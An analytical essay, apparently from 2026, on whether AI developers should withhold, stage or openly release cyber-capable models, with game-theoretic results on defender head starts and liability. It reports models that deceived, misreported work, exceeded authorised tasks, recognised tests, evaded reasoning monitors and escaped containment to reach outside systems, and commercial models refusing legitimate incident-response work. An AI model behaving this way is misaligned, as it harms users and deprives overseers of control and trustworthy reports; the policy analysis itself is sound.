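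Anthropic says it may still slow down or hold back releases, even when doing so is costly. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that the company also delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so that it could strengthen security. The old pledge set a condition for continuing, and outsiders could at least ask whether the company had met it. They have less to check when the company says only that it may hold a model back.

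### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

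The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain's remark that it was less "lazy" about difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would act without authorisation.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, which could harm even an honest user, and not because it had reached a new capability threshold. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Critical for cybersecurity. For example, an accountant might ask a model like GPT-6.1 Astra to correct one spreadsheet, and it might alter several others without mentioning it. Checking the accountant's identity would not prevent this. Withholding is therefore easier to justify for such a model than for one that is dangerous only when someone misuses it.

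OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only seven weeks after the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

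GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make waiting less useful. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developer may learn very little from another year of tests.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of OpenAI's decision but objected that it had been left to a private company.

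### The benefits forgone

Withholding a model also deprives people of its benefits. In the invented example, the first year's benefits are 10, but if they were above 60, immediate release would be better despite the risk. The benefits could be large for a model that finds software flaws, because attackers can exploit any flaw that nobody has repaired.

The public can still get some benefits from a model that is withheld. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. Exame reported that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, said they had verified it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

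A company can withhold a model and still publish the proofs it produces, which others can check. But this only helps with problems the company chooses to work on. A small business, for example, couldn't use the model to check its own software.

### A withheld model is still in use

Withholding a model does not remove all of its risks, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. *Under the Radar*, by the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Employees typically have unrestricted access to these models and could misuse them. A foreign government could also steal one and gain abilities that defenders outside the company lack. The institute bases its concern about employees largely on how many of them are foreign nationals. That is weak evidence about any individual,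 but unrestricted access is a risk whatever an employee's nationality.

The institute also warns that the US government may not know what withheld models can do. The government's voluntary testing scheme, set up in June 2026, covers models that a company plans to release, and it is unclear whether officials can test models it keeps internal.

Unreleased models have caused security incidents without the involvement of outside users. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, two OpenAI models escaped containment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, bypassed that restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about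 another two and a half hours.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it no longer gives its frontier models live internet access during training. But once a model is in internal use, employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves such tools.

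Companies also use their best internal models to speed up AI research. While a withheld model is being tested, the developer may be using it to build a more dangerous one, and the tests reveal little about that new model. Stopping training altogether, as some employees want, would avoid this problem, but it would also mean giving up whatever the next model could have discovered.

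## The case for giving defenders access first

Defenders cannot use a withheld model to repair their software. While the release of Mythos was pending, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the debate should be about who gets such tools first. It said that attackers would keep trying to obtain them whether or not the American public had access, and that banks, hospitals and utilities would remain vulnerable while they waited.

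American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* quotes Jake Scheetz of the security firm NetSPI, who called the restricted release of Mythos Preview a "rare example of a capability reaching defenders meaningfully ahead of attackers". He said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so its early users had many to fix before the details became public.

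### What disclosure deadlines achieved

People who find flaws in other companies' software have long faced a similar timing problem. If they publish a flaw immediately, attackers can use it before a patch exists. If they keep it from the public, the vendor has little reason to fix it quickly, because its customers bear much of the harm from an attack.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that gives the vendor a protected period before publishing a flaw, while the vendor decides when to release a patch. The best deadline lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and gives the vendor enough time to prepare a patch but a reason to start soon. Suppose a vendor needs 60 days to write and test a patch. Immediate publication would expose its customers for two months, but without a deadline the vendor might put the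 work off for a year. The software industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

According to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, such a deadline protects users only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers find it independently, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. AI makes all of this less likely. An attacker with a good model can find the same flaw cheaply, or compare the patched program with the old one and build an exploit within hours.

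The average time between the publication of a flaw and a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to less than four hours in 2026, according to Zero Day Clock, a website cited by the Miami Herald that tracks how quickly attackers exploit flaws. Software companies take an average of about 63 days to fix a flaw, according to a figure cited by Landolt and colleagues.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, found that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is hard, a published patch reveals a flaw that attackers might never have found. But attackers who can search easily would probably have found it anyway, and disclosure gives users the chance to protect themselves. AI makes searching easier, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, but secrecy also no longer gives defenders much of a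 head start. A developer can still give them one by controlling who has the better model.

### A race over unequal distances

Landolt and colleagues treat a model's release as a game in which the laboratory moves first. It commits to a window of W weeks during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the old one. Afterwards both have the new model. A window of zero weeks is a public release. The laboratory can also withhold the new model, leaving both sides with the old one.

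The defender and the attacker compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. Each can attempt one step a week, and a better AI model makes the attempt more likely to succeed. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can reverse-engineer it instead of searching for the flaw. An attack does one unit of damage if no users have installed the patch, half a unit if half have, and none if all have.

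Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week to find each side's best strategy. They then look for the window that maximises

U = u − cW

where u is the defender's welfare and c is the cost of holding the model back for another week. Welfare is negative because it consists of the damage from attacks and the small cost of the defender's own work.

If a step has a chance p of succeeding in a given week, it takes 1/p weeks on average, and a series of steps takes the sum of these times. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has an estimated 31% chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of writing an exploit, so the attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7 weeks. The defender has an estimated 31% chance of finding the flaw, 31% of writing a patch and 37% of completing the tests, and then needs a week to ship the patch. This takes about 10 weeks, not counting the time users take to install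 the patch. The table gives the results for a single flaw and ignores the possibility of reverse-engineering.

| Models in use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Patch fully installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | Week 39 | Week 35 | Week 44 |
| Both sides have Claude Opus 4.6 | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 22 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | Week 7 | Week 10 | Week 19 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | Week 12 | Week 10 | Week 19 |

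Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but users take nine weeks to install a patch whichever model wrote it. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the average time between a working exploit and full installation of the patch grows from about four weeks to 12. Landolt and colleagues estimate that with the two older models they studied, the defender on average ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit. Their claim that the attacker is ready first is true on average only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

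In the full game with two flaws, when both sides have the same model, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's welfare barely improves, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The average attack presumably does less damage with the newer model, because more users are already protected when patches come sooner.

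This result may depend on the game ending after 48 weeks. With GPT-4o, an attacker needs 39 weeks on average to produce an exploit for a single flaw, so the game leaves out much of the damage that would follow. With Mythos Preview, both sides usually finish well before the end. A longer game would add more damage in the GPT-4o case, and might show that defenders do gain when both sides get a better model.

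Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and then fixed them, so they will never again be available to attackers. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, better models could eventually help its maintainers remove most of them, even if attackers have the same models. *Deception and Detection* (2026), an article in *International Security*, argues that AI strengthens cyber defence more than offence.

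### What a head start changes

If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships in week 10 on average, while the exploit is not ready until week 12. The defender goes from three weeks behind the attacker to more than a week ahead. In the two-flaw game, maintaining this gap for all 48 weeks raises the defender's welfare from −13.22 to −9.47 and reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. The defender's losses are still about 72% of what they would be under public release, partly because some attackers get lucky and partly because users are slow to install the patch.

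Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides creates no such gap, so in this game it is worse than a well-chosen period of early access for defenders. But the game covers only attacks on software and leaves out unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, which led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

How much a head start helps also depends on what the new model is better at. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance of writing an exploit rose from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%. Releasing such a model to everyone helps the attacker more than the defender, so giving the defender access first matters more. If a model mainly improved the testing of patches, the defender would need a much shorter head start, or perhaps none.

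Landolt and colleagues varied the chance of success at each step and found that writing and testing patches affected the defender's welfare most. A software company that gets early access but has too few engineers to test its patches may therefore gain little. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. In its model, each unpatched flaw attracts a growing number of attackers. If their activity outgrows either the defender's ability to find flaws or its ability to patch them, the expected number of exploits grows without limit. An early-access programme that only supplied a better scanner could still leave patching as a bottleneck.

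Faster installation would also protect users from attackers who study the patch. In the two-flaw game, up to 54% of exploits come from reverse-engineering patches when users are slow to install them, but none do when users install them within about two weeks.

### How long the window should last

For the release of Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best window for excluding the attacker is 24 weeks when there are two flaws. Compared with public release, this window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and reduces the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. It achieves about 93% of the improvement from excluding the attacker for all 48 weeks, with half the delay. By the 25th week, most users have installed their patches, so another week of exclusion protects few people.

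With a single flaw, the best window is only 12 weeks, because the defender does not have to divide its time. Landolt and colleagues used this simpler game to test how much the result depends on their estimates. For each new model, they drew 150 random sets of success rates around the estimates and solved the game for each set.

| New model, and the model it replaced | Share of draws in which a window was best | Median window | Average fall in attack frequency |
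|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini, after GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, after o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Mythos Preview, after Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

Giving defenders access first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, but the best length for that window was much less certain. For Opus 4.6, the middle 80% of results ranged from two to 15 weeks. Real software contains far more than two flaws, and Landolt and colleagues did not go beyond three because the calculation becomes too large. The best window is twice as long for two flaws as for one, but this does not show how long it should be for a browser with hundreds.

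Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale nine weeks after it announced Project Glasswing, which is sooner than either calculation suggests. However, defenders who used Mythos 5 kept most of their advantage as long as Fable 5's safeguards worked. Splitting a model this way also reduces what users lose during a long window, because only the restricted functions are delayed.

### How far to trust these results

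To estimate the success rates, Landolt and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked for estimates from each based on test results and the developers' own reports. Five copies of one model are likely to share many more mistakes than five human experts would. The random draws reflect how much the five roles disagreed, so they would not reveal an error that all five share. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how much a new model helps attackers, the estimated benefit of a window is too high in nearly every draw.

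The loss from delaying general release is also an assumption. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and set it at 0.05, within the range where a limited window is best. This means that one week's delay counts as a loss equal to 5% of the damage from one attack on completely unpatched users. If the loss were much larger, the laboratory would release the model at once, and if there were no loss, it would have no reason to end the window early. The calculations therefore support a head start only if the loss from making everyone else wait is fairly small.

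A real company might also choose a shorter window than the laboratory in the game, which gives the defender's losses as much weight as its own costs. If the laboratory gave those losses only a tenth of that weight, the 24-week window would bring it a benefit of about 0.35 and a cost of 1.2, so it would rather release the model immediately. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's choice can fall short of what is best for society.

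Some of their simplifications have the opposite effect. Their attacker wants only to cause damage and ignores its expenses, so it attacks more than a criminal who has to make a profit. Their defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real company can do.

The game also has a single defender who protects everybody. In practice, an attacker who found a member of Project Glasswing well protected could turn to a company outside the programme. The case for broad access depends largely on these excluded defenders.

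The most doubtful assumption is that no attacker gets the new model before the defenders' early-access window closes. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry* reports that a group on a private Discord channel apparently got access to Mythos on the day of its launch, through one of Anthropic's outside vendors. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also mentions unauthorised use. A serious leak could make a window worse than public release, because attackers would have the model while most defenders were still waiting for it. But one small group with access is much less dangerous than every criminal gang having it, and the developer of a hosted model can cut the group off once it notices.

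Attackers may also get a similar model from someone else. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, calls restrictions on models such as Mythos a temporary solution. It points to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that early research suggests may be as good at cybersecurity. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable abilities in just under a year, if it doesn't already. A lead of nearly a year would be long enough for a 24-week window. If China already has such a model, the window cannot protect anyone from the Chinese state, though it may still hold back criminals who lack the skill or computing power to use an open model well.

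Defenders therefore do not know how much time they have. In the game, the laboratory announces the length of the window and keeps to it. FS-ISAC, which shares threat information among financial companies, warned its members of an "unknown window" before attackers gained access. It advised them to start with flaws they already knew about and to patch systems exposed to the internet first. That advice makes sense if attackers might gain access next week, but a bank that could count on six months might start by replacing its oldest software. A developer could make early access more useful by promising a minimum period, although it cannot promise that rivals will wait too.

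A head start is also less useful where defenders have no equivalent of a software patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A laboratory that learns of a dangerous change to a virus may need years to develop a vaccine, and a head start of a few months would end long before then.

### Making defenders use the time

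Early access achieves nothing if the defender doesn't fix its security flaws, and a company may leave them unfixed when others would bear most of the damage. The ESRB (2026), an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned that AI models with advanced cyber abilities had drastically increased the risks to both individual institutions and the system as a whole. A bank that considers only its own losses would therefore spend too little on preventing a breach.

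*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines how to combine liability for harm with a defensive window, a period when only defenders have access. In its model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. During the window, the bank searches alone. It searches harder when it would have to pay for more of the damage.

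Making the bank pay for all of the damage may not be best. The bank would spend more to repair its flaws quickly, but an attacker who expects this has less time to find a flaw and so searches faster. Part of the bank's extra spending then goes on keeping up with an attacker it has caused to speed up.

An invented example shows how this can make full liability worse than partial liability. Suppose a breach would do $100 million of damage, and the bank can spend $5 million on an ordinary search or $15 million on an intensive one. The last column is the bank's spending plus the expected damage, in millions of dollars.

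| Timing and liability | Bank's spending | Chance of a breach | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release, half liability | 5 | 30% | 35 |
| Immediate release, full liability, if the attacker did not react | 15 | 18% | 33 |
| Immediate release, full liability, attacker hurries | 15 | 24% | 39 |
| Window first, half liability | 5 | 25% | 30 |
| Window first, full liability | 15 | 12% | 27 |

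With immediate release and half liability, an intensive search would reduce the expected damage by $12 million if the attacker kept to the same pace. The bank would save only $6 million of that, and the intensive search costs $10 million more than the ordinary one, so it chooses the ordinary search. Under full liability it would save all $12 million, so it chooses the intensive search. The attacker expects this and hurries, so the chance of a breach falls only to 24%. The bank spends an extra $10 million to prevent $6 million of damage, leaving society $4 million worse off than under half liability.

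Cutting back to an ordinary search would leave the bank worse off. If an ordinary search would leave a 38% chance of a breach against a hurrying attacker, cutting back would save $10 million but add $14 million of expected damage. The bank would do better if it could convince the attacker in advance that it would search less, but under full liability the attacker has no reason to believe this.

A window changes the result because the bank can do much of its searching before the attacker begins. Many of the flaws are gone by then, so the attacker gains less by hurrying. With the window, full liability reduces the total cost in the example from $30 million to $27 million. In general, Gans finds that a longer window never lowers the best level of liability. If the window is long enough, full liability is best, at least in the main case he analyses, where the bank starts with little exposure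 to attack. That result may not hold for a bank that runs decades of old software, in which a model like Mythos might find a great many flaws.

The attacker might also give up instead of hurrying. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to a level of investment in finding and fixing flaws before the attacker decides how hard to search for them. Enough investment deters the attack by making the search unprofitable. The paper covers attacks on AI systems, for example through misleading text in a document that an AI assistant reads, but someone who wants to rob a bank faces the same choice. If strong defences make attackers give up, full liability looks better than it does in Gans's model. Criminals who want a quick profit are more likely to give up than a government that wants access to one particular bank.

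Attackers who give up on one bank may move to another. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that companies can spend too much on their own defences, because those defences partly work by diverting attacks to others, and too little on pooling what they know about attacks. If liability leads a large bank to strengthen its defences and attackers turn to a small hospital instead, the fall in the bank's losses overstates the benefit to society. This is less of a problem when the bank reports a flaw in widely used software and the vendor fixes it for everyone.

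Gans's results suggest that liability should depend partly on when a company got access. A bank that had Mythos Preview for months before attackers had anything similar could reasonably face full liability for a flaw it should have found. A small bank that got a comparable model on the same day as the attackers had no head start, and holding it fully liable might mostly make the attackers hurry. If the law doesn't distinguish between them, both banks may face more liability. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns all commercial organisations, in *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now*, that the new models immediately increase their legal risk and potential liability.

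### When to withhold, stage or release

Gans also lets the policymaker choose liability and the length of the window together. It may be best to withhold the model, give defenders access first or release it immediately, depending in large part on how valuable the model would be to everyone else.

To extend the invented example, suppose that releasing the model immediately would bring V million dollars of other benefits, and that a window would sacrifice a fifth of them. Withholding the model would sacrifice them all but reduce the total cost of searches and breaches to $10 million, because the attacker would have only older tools. With the better level of liability in each case, society's net benefit is

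- V − 35 with immediate release and half liability
- 0.8V − 27 with a window and full liability
- −10 with withholding

Withholding is best if the other benefits are below about $21 million, giving the bank access first is best between $21 million and $40 million, and immediate release is best above $40 million. As the model becomes more valuable to other users, the policymaker in the example gives up the window and reduces the bank's liability at the same time. Gans likewise finds that when broad access is more valuable, it can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. He also allows for compromises that the example leaves out, such as a short window with partial liability.

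Gans finds that staged access becomes the best choice in more circumstances if better models make both the bank and the attacker more productive at searching. But the early-access window need not become longer, perhaps because the bank also finishes its search sooner. Estimates by Landolt and colleagues are consistent with this. The median window for one flaw fell from 25 weeks for o4-mini to 12 weeks for Mythos Preview, although the two models also differed in how much they improved on their predecessors.

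Gans assumes that the bank can repair whatever it finds. In practice, a bank often runs software from other companies, so it may find a flaw within days and then wait weeks for the vendor's patch. Making the bank pay for a breach in the meantime would do little to speed up the repair. The vendor needs early access too, and the liability that matters may be the vendor's.

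## The case for broad access

People who favour broad access argue that restrictions hold back small defenders more than capable attackers. If a foreign intelligence agency can't get an approved account, it can steal someone else's, use another company's model or train its own. A small town's water company is unlikely to do any of these things, so it has to wait for access. Some supporters therefore want developers to publish model weights. Others would keep models hosted and let anyone who passes checks use them for security work.

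OpenAI made the case for hosted access in April 2026. Its action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues against limiting models with advanced cyber abilities to a very small number of approved partners, because attackers will not wait for a general release and can already do real harm with mid-range models. OpenAI also thought these abilities would almost certainly spread worldwide, so it wanted to equip as many trusted defenders as possible first. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that OpenAI should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", as Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. She also did not want to reserve the tools for "the Fortune 50".

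OpenAI wanted to give more defenders access, but it still wrote the admission rules and chose which models the rules covered. It accepted that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not operate such models themselves, and intended to reach them through security vendors and similar intermediaries. For these defenders, a shortage of skilled staff may be a bigger obstacle than the access rules.

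*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats verified access as a middle option between limiting access to a small closed group and releasing the model publicly. It adds that when a programme is completely closed, outsiders cannot measure what the model has found.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues for both wide hosted access and more open weights. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He expects AI to help skilled attackers less, because they can already break into any organisation they choose. He also thinks they will avoid hosted models, where the provider can watch and block them, and use open models with the safety training removed. If he is right, opening a monitored service to more defenders would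 give these attackers little. But the same reasoning counts against publishing the weights, because attackers could then use the stronger model without being monitored.

Safeguards can hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face responded to the July 2026 attack. Its team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, models from commercial providers refused because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies the refusing model as Anthropic's Opus, but Commey notes that Hugging Face named no provider.

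Hugging Face recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model of their own to fall back on. Commey points out that a developer could supply such a model privately, or offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals. Either would have solved Hugging Face's problem without open weights, but in July 2026 the open model was the one it could get.

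### Comparing a model with its substitutes

The argument that attackers have other options draws on the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already make possible. For example, if a model describes a dangerous virus using only information that anyone can find on Wikipedia, the marginal risk is low, even if the answer looks alarming. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers.

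Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing this risk. An analyst should

1. identify the attackers, their resources and their method
2. establish how much risk already exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. show what open models add to the risk
5. consider how easily new defences could counter the addition
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

A review of seven earlier studies of misuse found that six had left steps of their analysis incomplete. Those six did not show on their own that open models had increased the danger, though they might still have been right about it.

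In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in helping attackers find software flaws. Attackers had long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for test attacks. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models. They also doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably recognise such misuse, because defenders search for flaws too. But they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models had made these much easier to produce and the researchers saw no good defence.

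The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. All three assumptions are doubtful for a model like Mythos Preview. Many defenders had no access to it, and Landolt and colleagues estimate that it improved exploit writing much more than patch writing. The 2024 finding is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, but a developer still has to consider what a new release would add to the tools attackers already have.

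Asking only how much risk a release adds to what already exists can hide a growing danger. Suppose five successive open models each make attacks 5% more common. Every release looks almost harmless compared with the previous model, but together they increase attacks by about 28%. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen risks, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself.

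### Concentration of power

Some supporters of broad access would object to restrictions even if the restrictions reduced attacks. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and US government agencies. It adds that less scrupulous companies could later cite the Mythos precedent to justify controlling who uses AI and what answers people get.

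One of its examples is Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the safeguards switched them to the older model on suspicion of distillation. AI researchers accused the company of hampering open-source research and misleading its users. Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and made the switches visible. A gatekeeper can thus use safeguards to hinder research by possible competitors, and users may not notice.

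Governments can use the same control. The US export order that month led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether, and the Stimson Center argues that this showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at will. They might turn to Chinese models instead. A hospital abroad that had downloaded a model's weights would have kept its copy, so it benefits from nobody being able to recall them. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that open models protect against government interference with information and services.

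Kapoor and colleagues describe two further dangers of closed models. The first is that developers alone decide what behaviour is acceptable, whereas anyone who runs an open model can change how it behaves. The second is that if thousands of products depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way. The Meltdown and Spectre flaws similarly affected computers everywhere because so many used processors from the same few makers.

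Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI would presumably be one of them. Verification open to all would let more people use its models, but OpenAI could still change the rules or close an account unless it released the models' weights openly.

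Even when a model's weights are open, much of the power stays with organisations that own enough computers to run it. Commey cites Kimi K3, an open model whose developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small hospital could download the weights but would have to pay someone else to host them. Kapoor and colleagues also think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the makers of such chips.

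The Stimson Center also argues that restricting access takes money and attention away from patching and stronger defences. It notes that the US government, while tightening control over AI, proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of its own cybersecurity agency. But it does not show that the tighter control led to the proposed cut, and a government could both restrict a model and pay for patching. The Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

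### Whom a restriction delays

Commey tests the argument about small defenders with a model of three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for substitutes when they cannot get a restricted model. Opportunistic attackers mostly misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software. The model compares four policies:

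- controlled access, in which the developer hosts or gates the model and never publishes the weights
- a defender-first window, after which it publishes the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

Under a restriction, each group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Theft, leaks, rival models and accounts bought through intermediaries add to the rate. The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows the effects of these rates after one year, assuming opportunistic attackers find no substitutes.

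| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Chance that only release would provide the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | No limit | 0% | 100% |

Immediate release would help defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because sophisticated attackers are more likely than defenders to find a substitute without it. It would help opportunistic attackers most.

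Commey also adds up how long each group can expect to have the capability under a restriction, counting later years for less. The total is

λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

where ρ is the discount rate. The total rises with λ, so restriction favours sophisticated attackers over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, the attackers' total is 2.09 years and the defenders' is 1.90. The attackers come out ahead, but only slightly.

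If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, the result reverses. In one of Commey's examples, the rate is 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, perhaps because defenders can buy a rival's product. Release then adds about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders after one year. Even when attackers find substitutes faster, release can help them more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

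Nobody has measured these rates. Tests of how far open models lag behind closed ones are relevant, but they do not show how soon a particular criminal gang or hospital could use a substitute.

### When a head start works

Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers get nothing better until the defenders' window closes. Commey drops this assumption. A head start then works only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends. The probability of this is

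μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first part is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it had no time limit. The second part is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

With Commey's baseline rates, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers more than a year. A one-year window therefore has about a 70% chance of working. The 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues favour for Mythos Preview would have about a 58% chance.

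If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. The probability for a one-year window is then about 0.11, and no extension of the window would raise it above one in nine. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise it to about 0.20. When attackers find substitutes this fast, a developer can therefore achieve more by helping defenders install patches than by extending the window.

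### When release beats control

In a simplified version of the model, Commey compares immediate release with controlled access as sophisticated attackers get faster at finding substitutes. The advantage of release is

A + B × λ/(λ + ρ)

A is the advantage of release over controlled access if these attackers never find a substitute, and it is negative when release is worse. B is the harm that controlled access would prevent if it denied them the capability forever. As attackers find a substitute faster, control prevents less of this harm, and the fraction it fails to prevent rises from zero towards one.

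Suppose B is 100 and the discount rate is 0.35. If A is −60, release matches control when the fraction is 0.6, which requires a λ of 0.525. Release is then the better policy if attackers take less than about 23 months on average to find a substitute. Otherwise, control is better.

Such a threshold may not exist. If A is −120, release is worse even when attackers find substitutes instantly, because opportunistic misuse or permanent losses outweigh everything that control fails to prevent. Release is better when A is 10, however long attackers take to find substitutes. Showing that capable attackers have alternatives is therefore not enough to justify release.

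The same applies to a government that already has an equally good model. Restriction cannot take that model away, but it may leave domestic defenders with worse tools. Commey finds release better in this case only if its benefits, including the harm that defenders prevent, outweigh the extra opportunistic misuse and the permanent losses.

### What the full model finds

The full model assumes that harm grows disproportionately as attackers pull further ahead of defenders. Commey evaluated the four policies at the baseline and then at 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

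| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights immediately | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights immediately | −1.955 | 6.8% |

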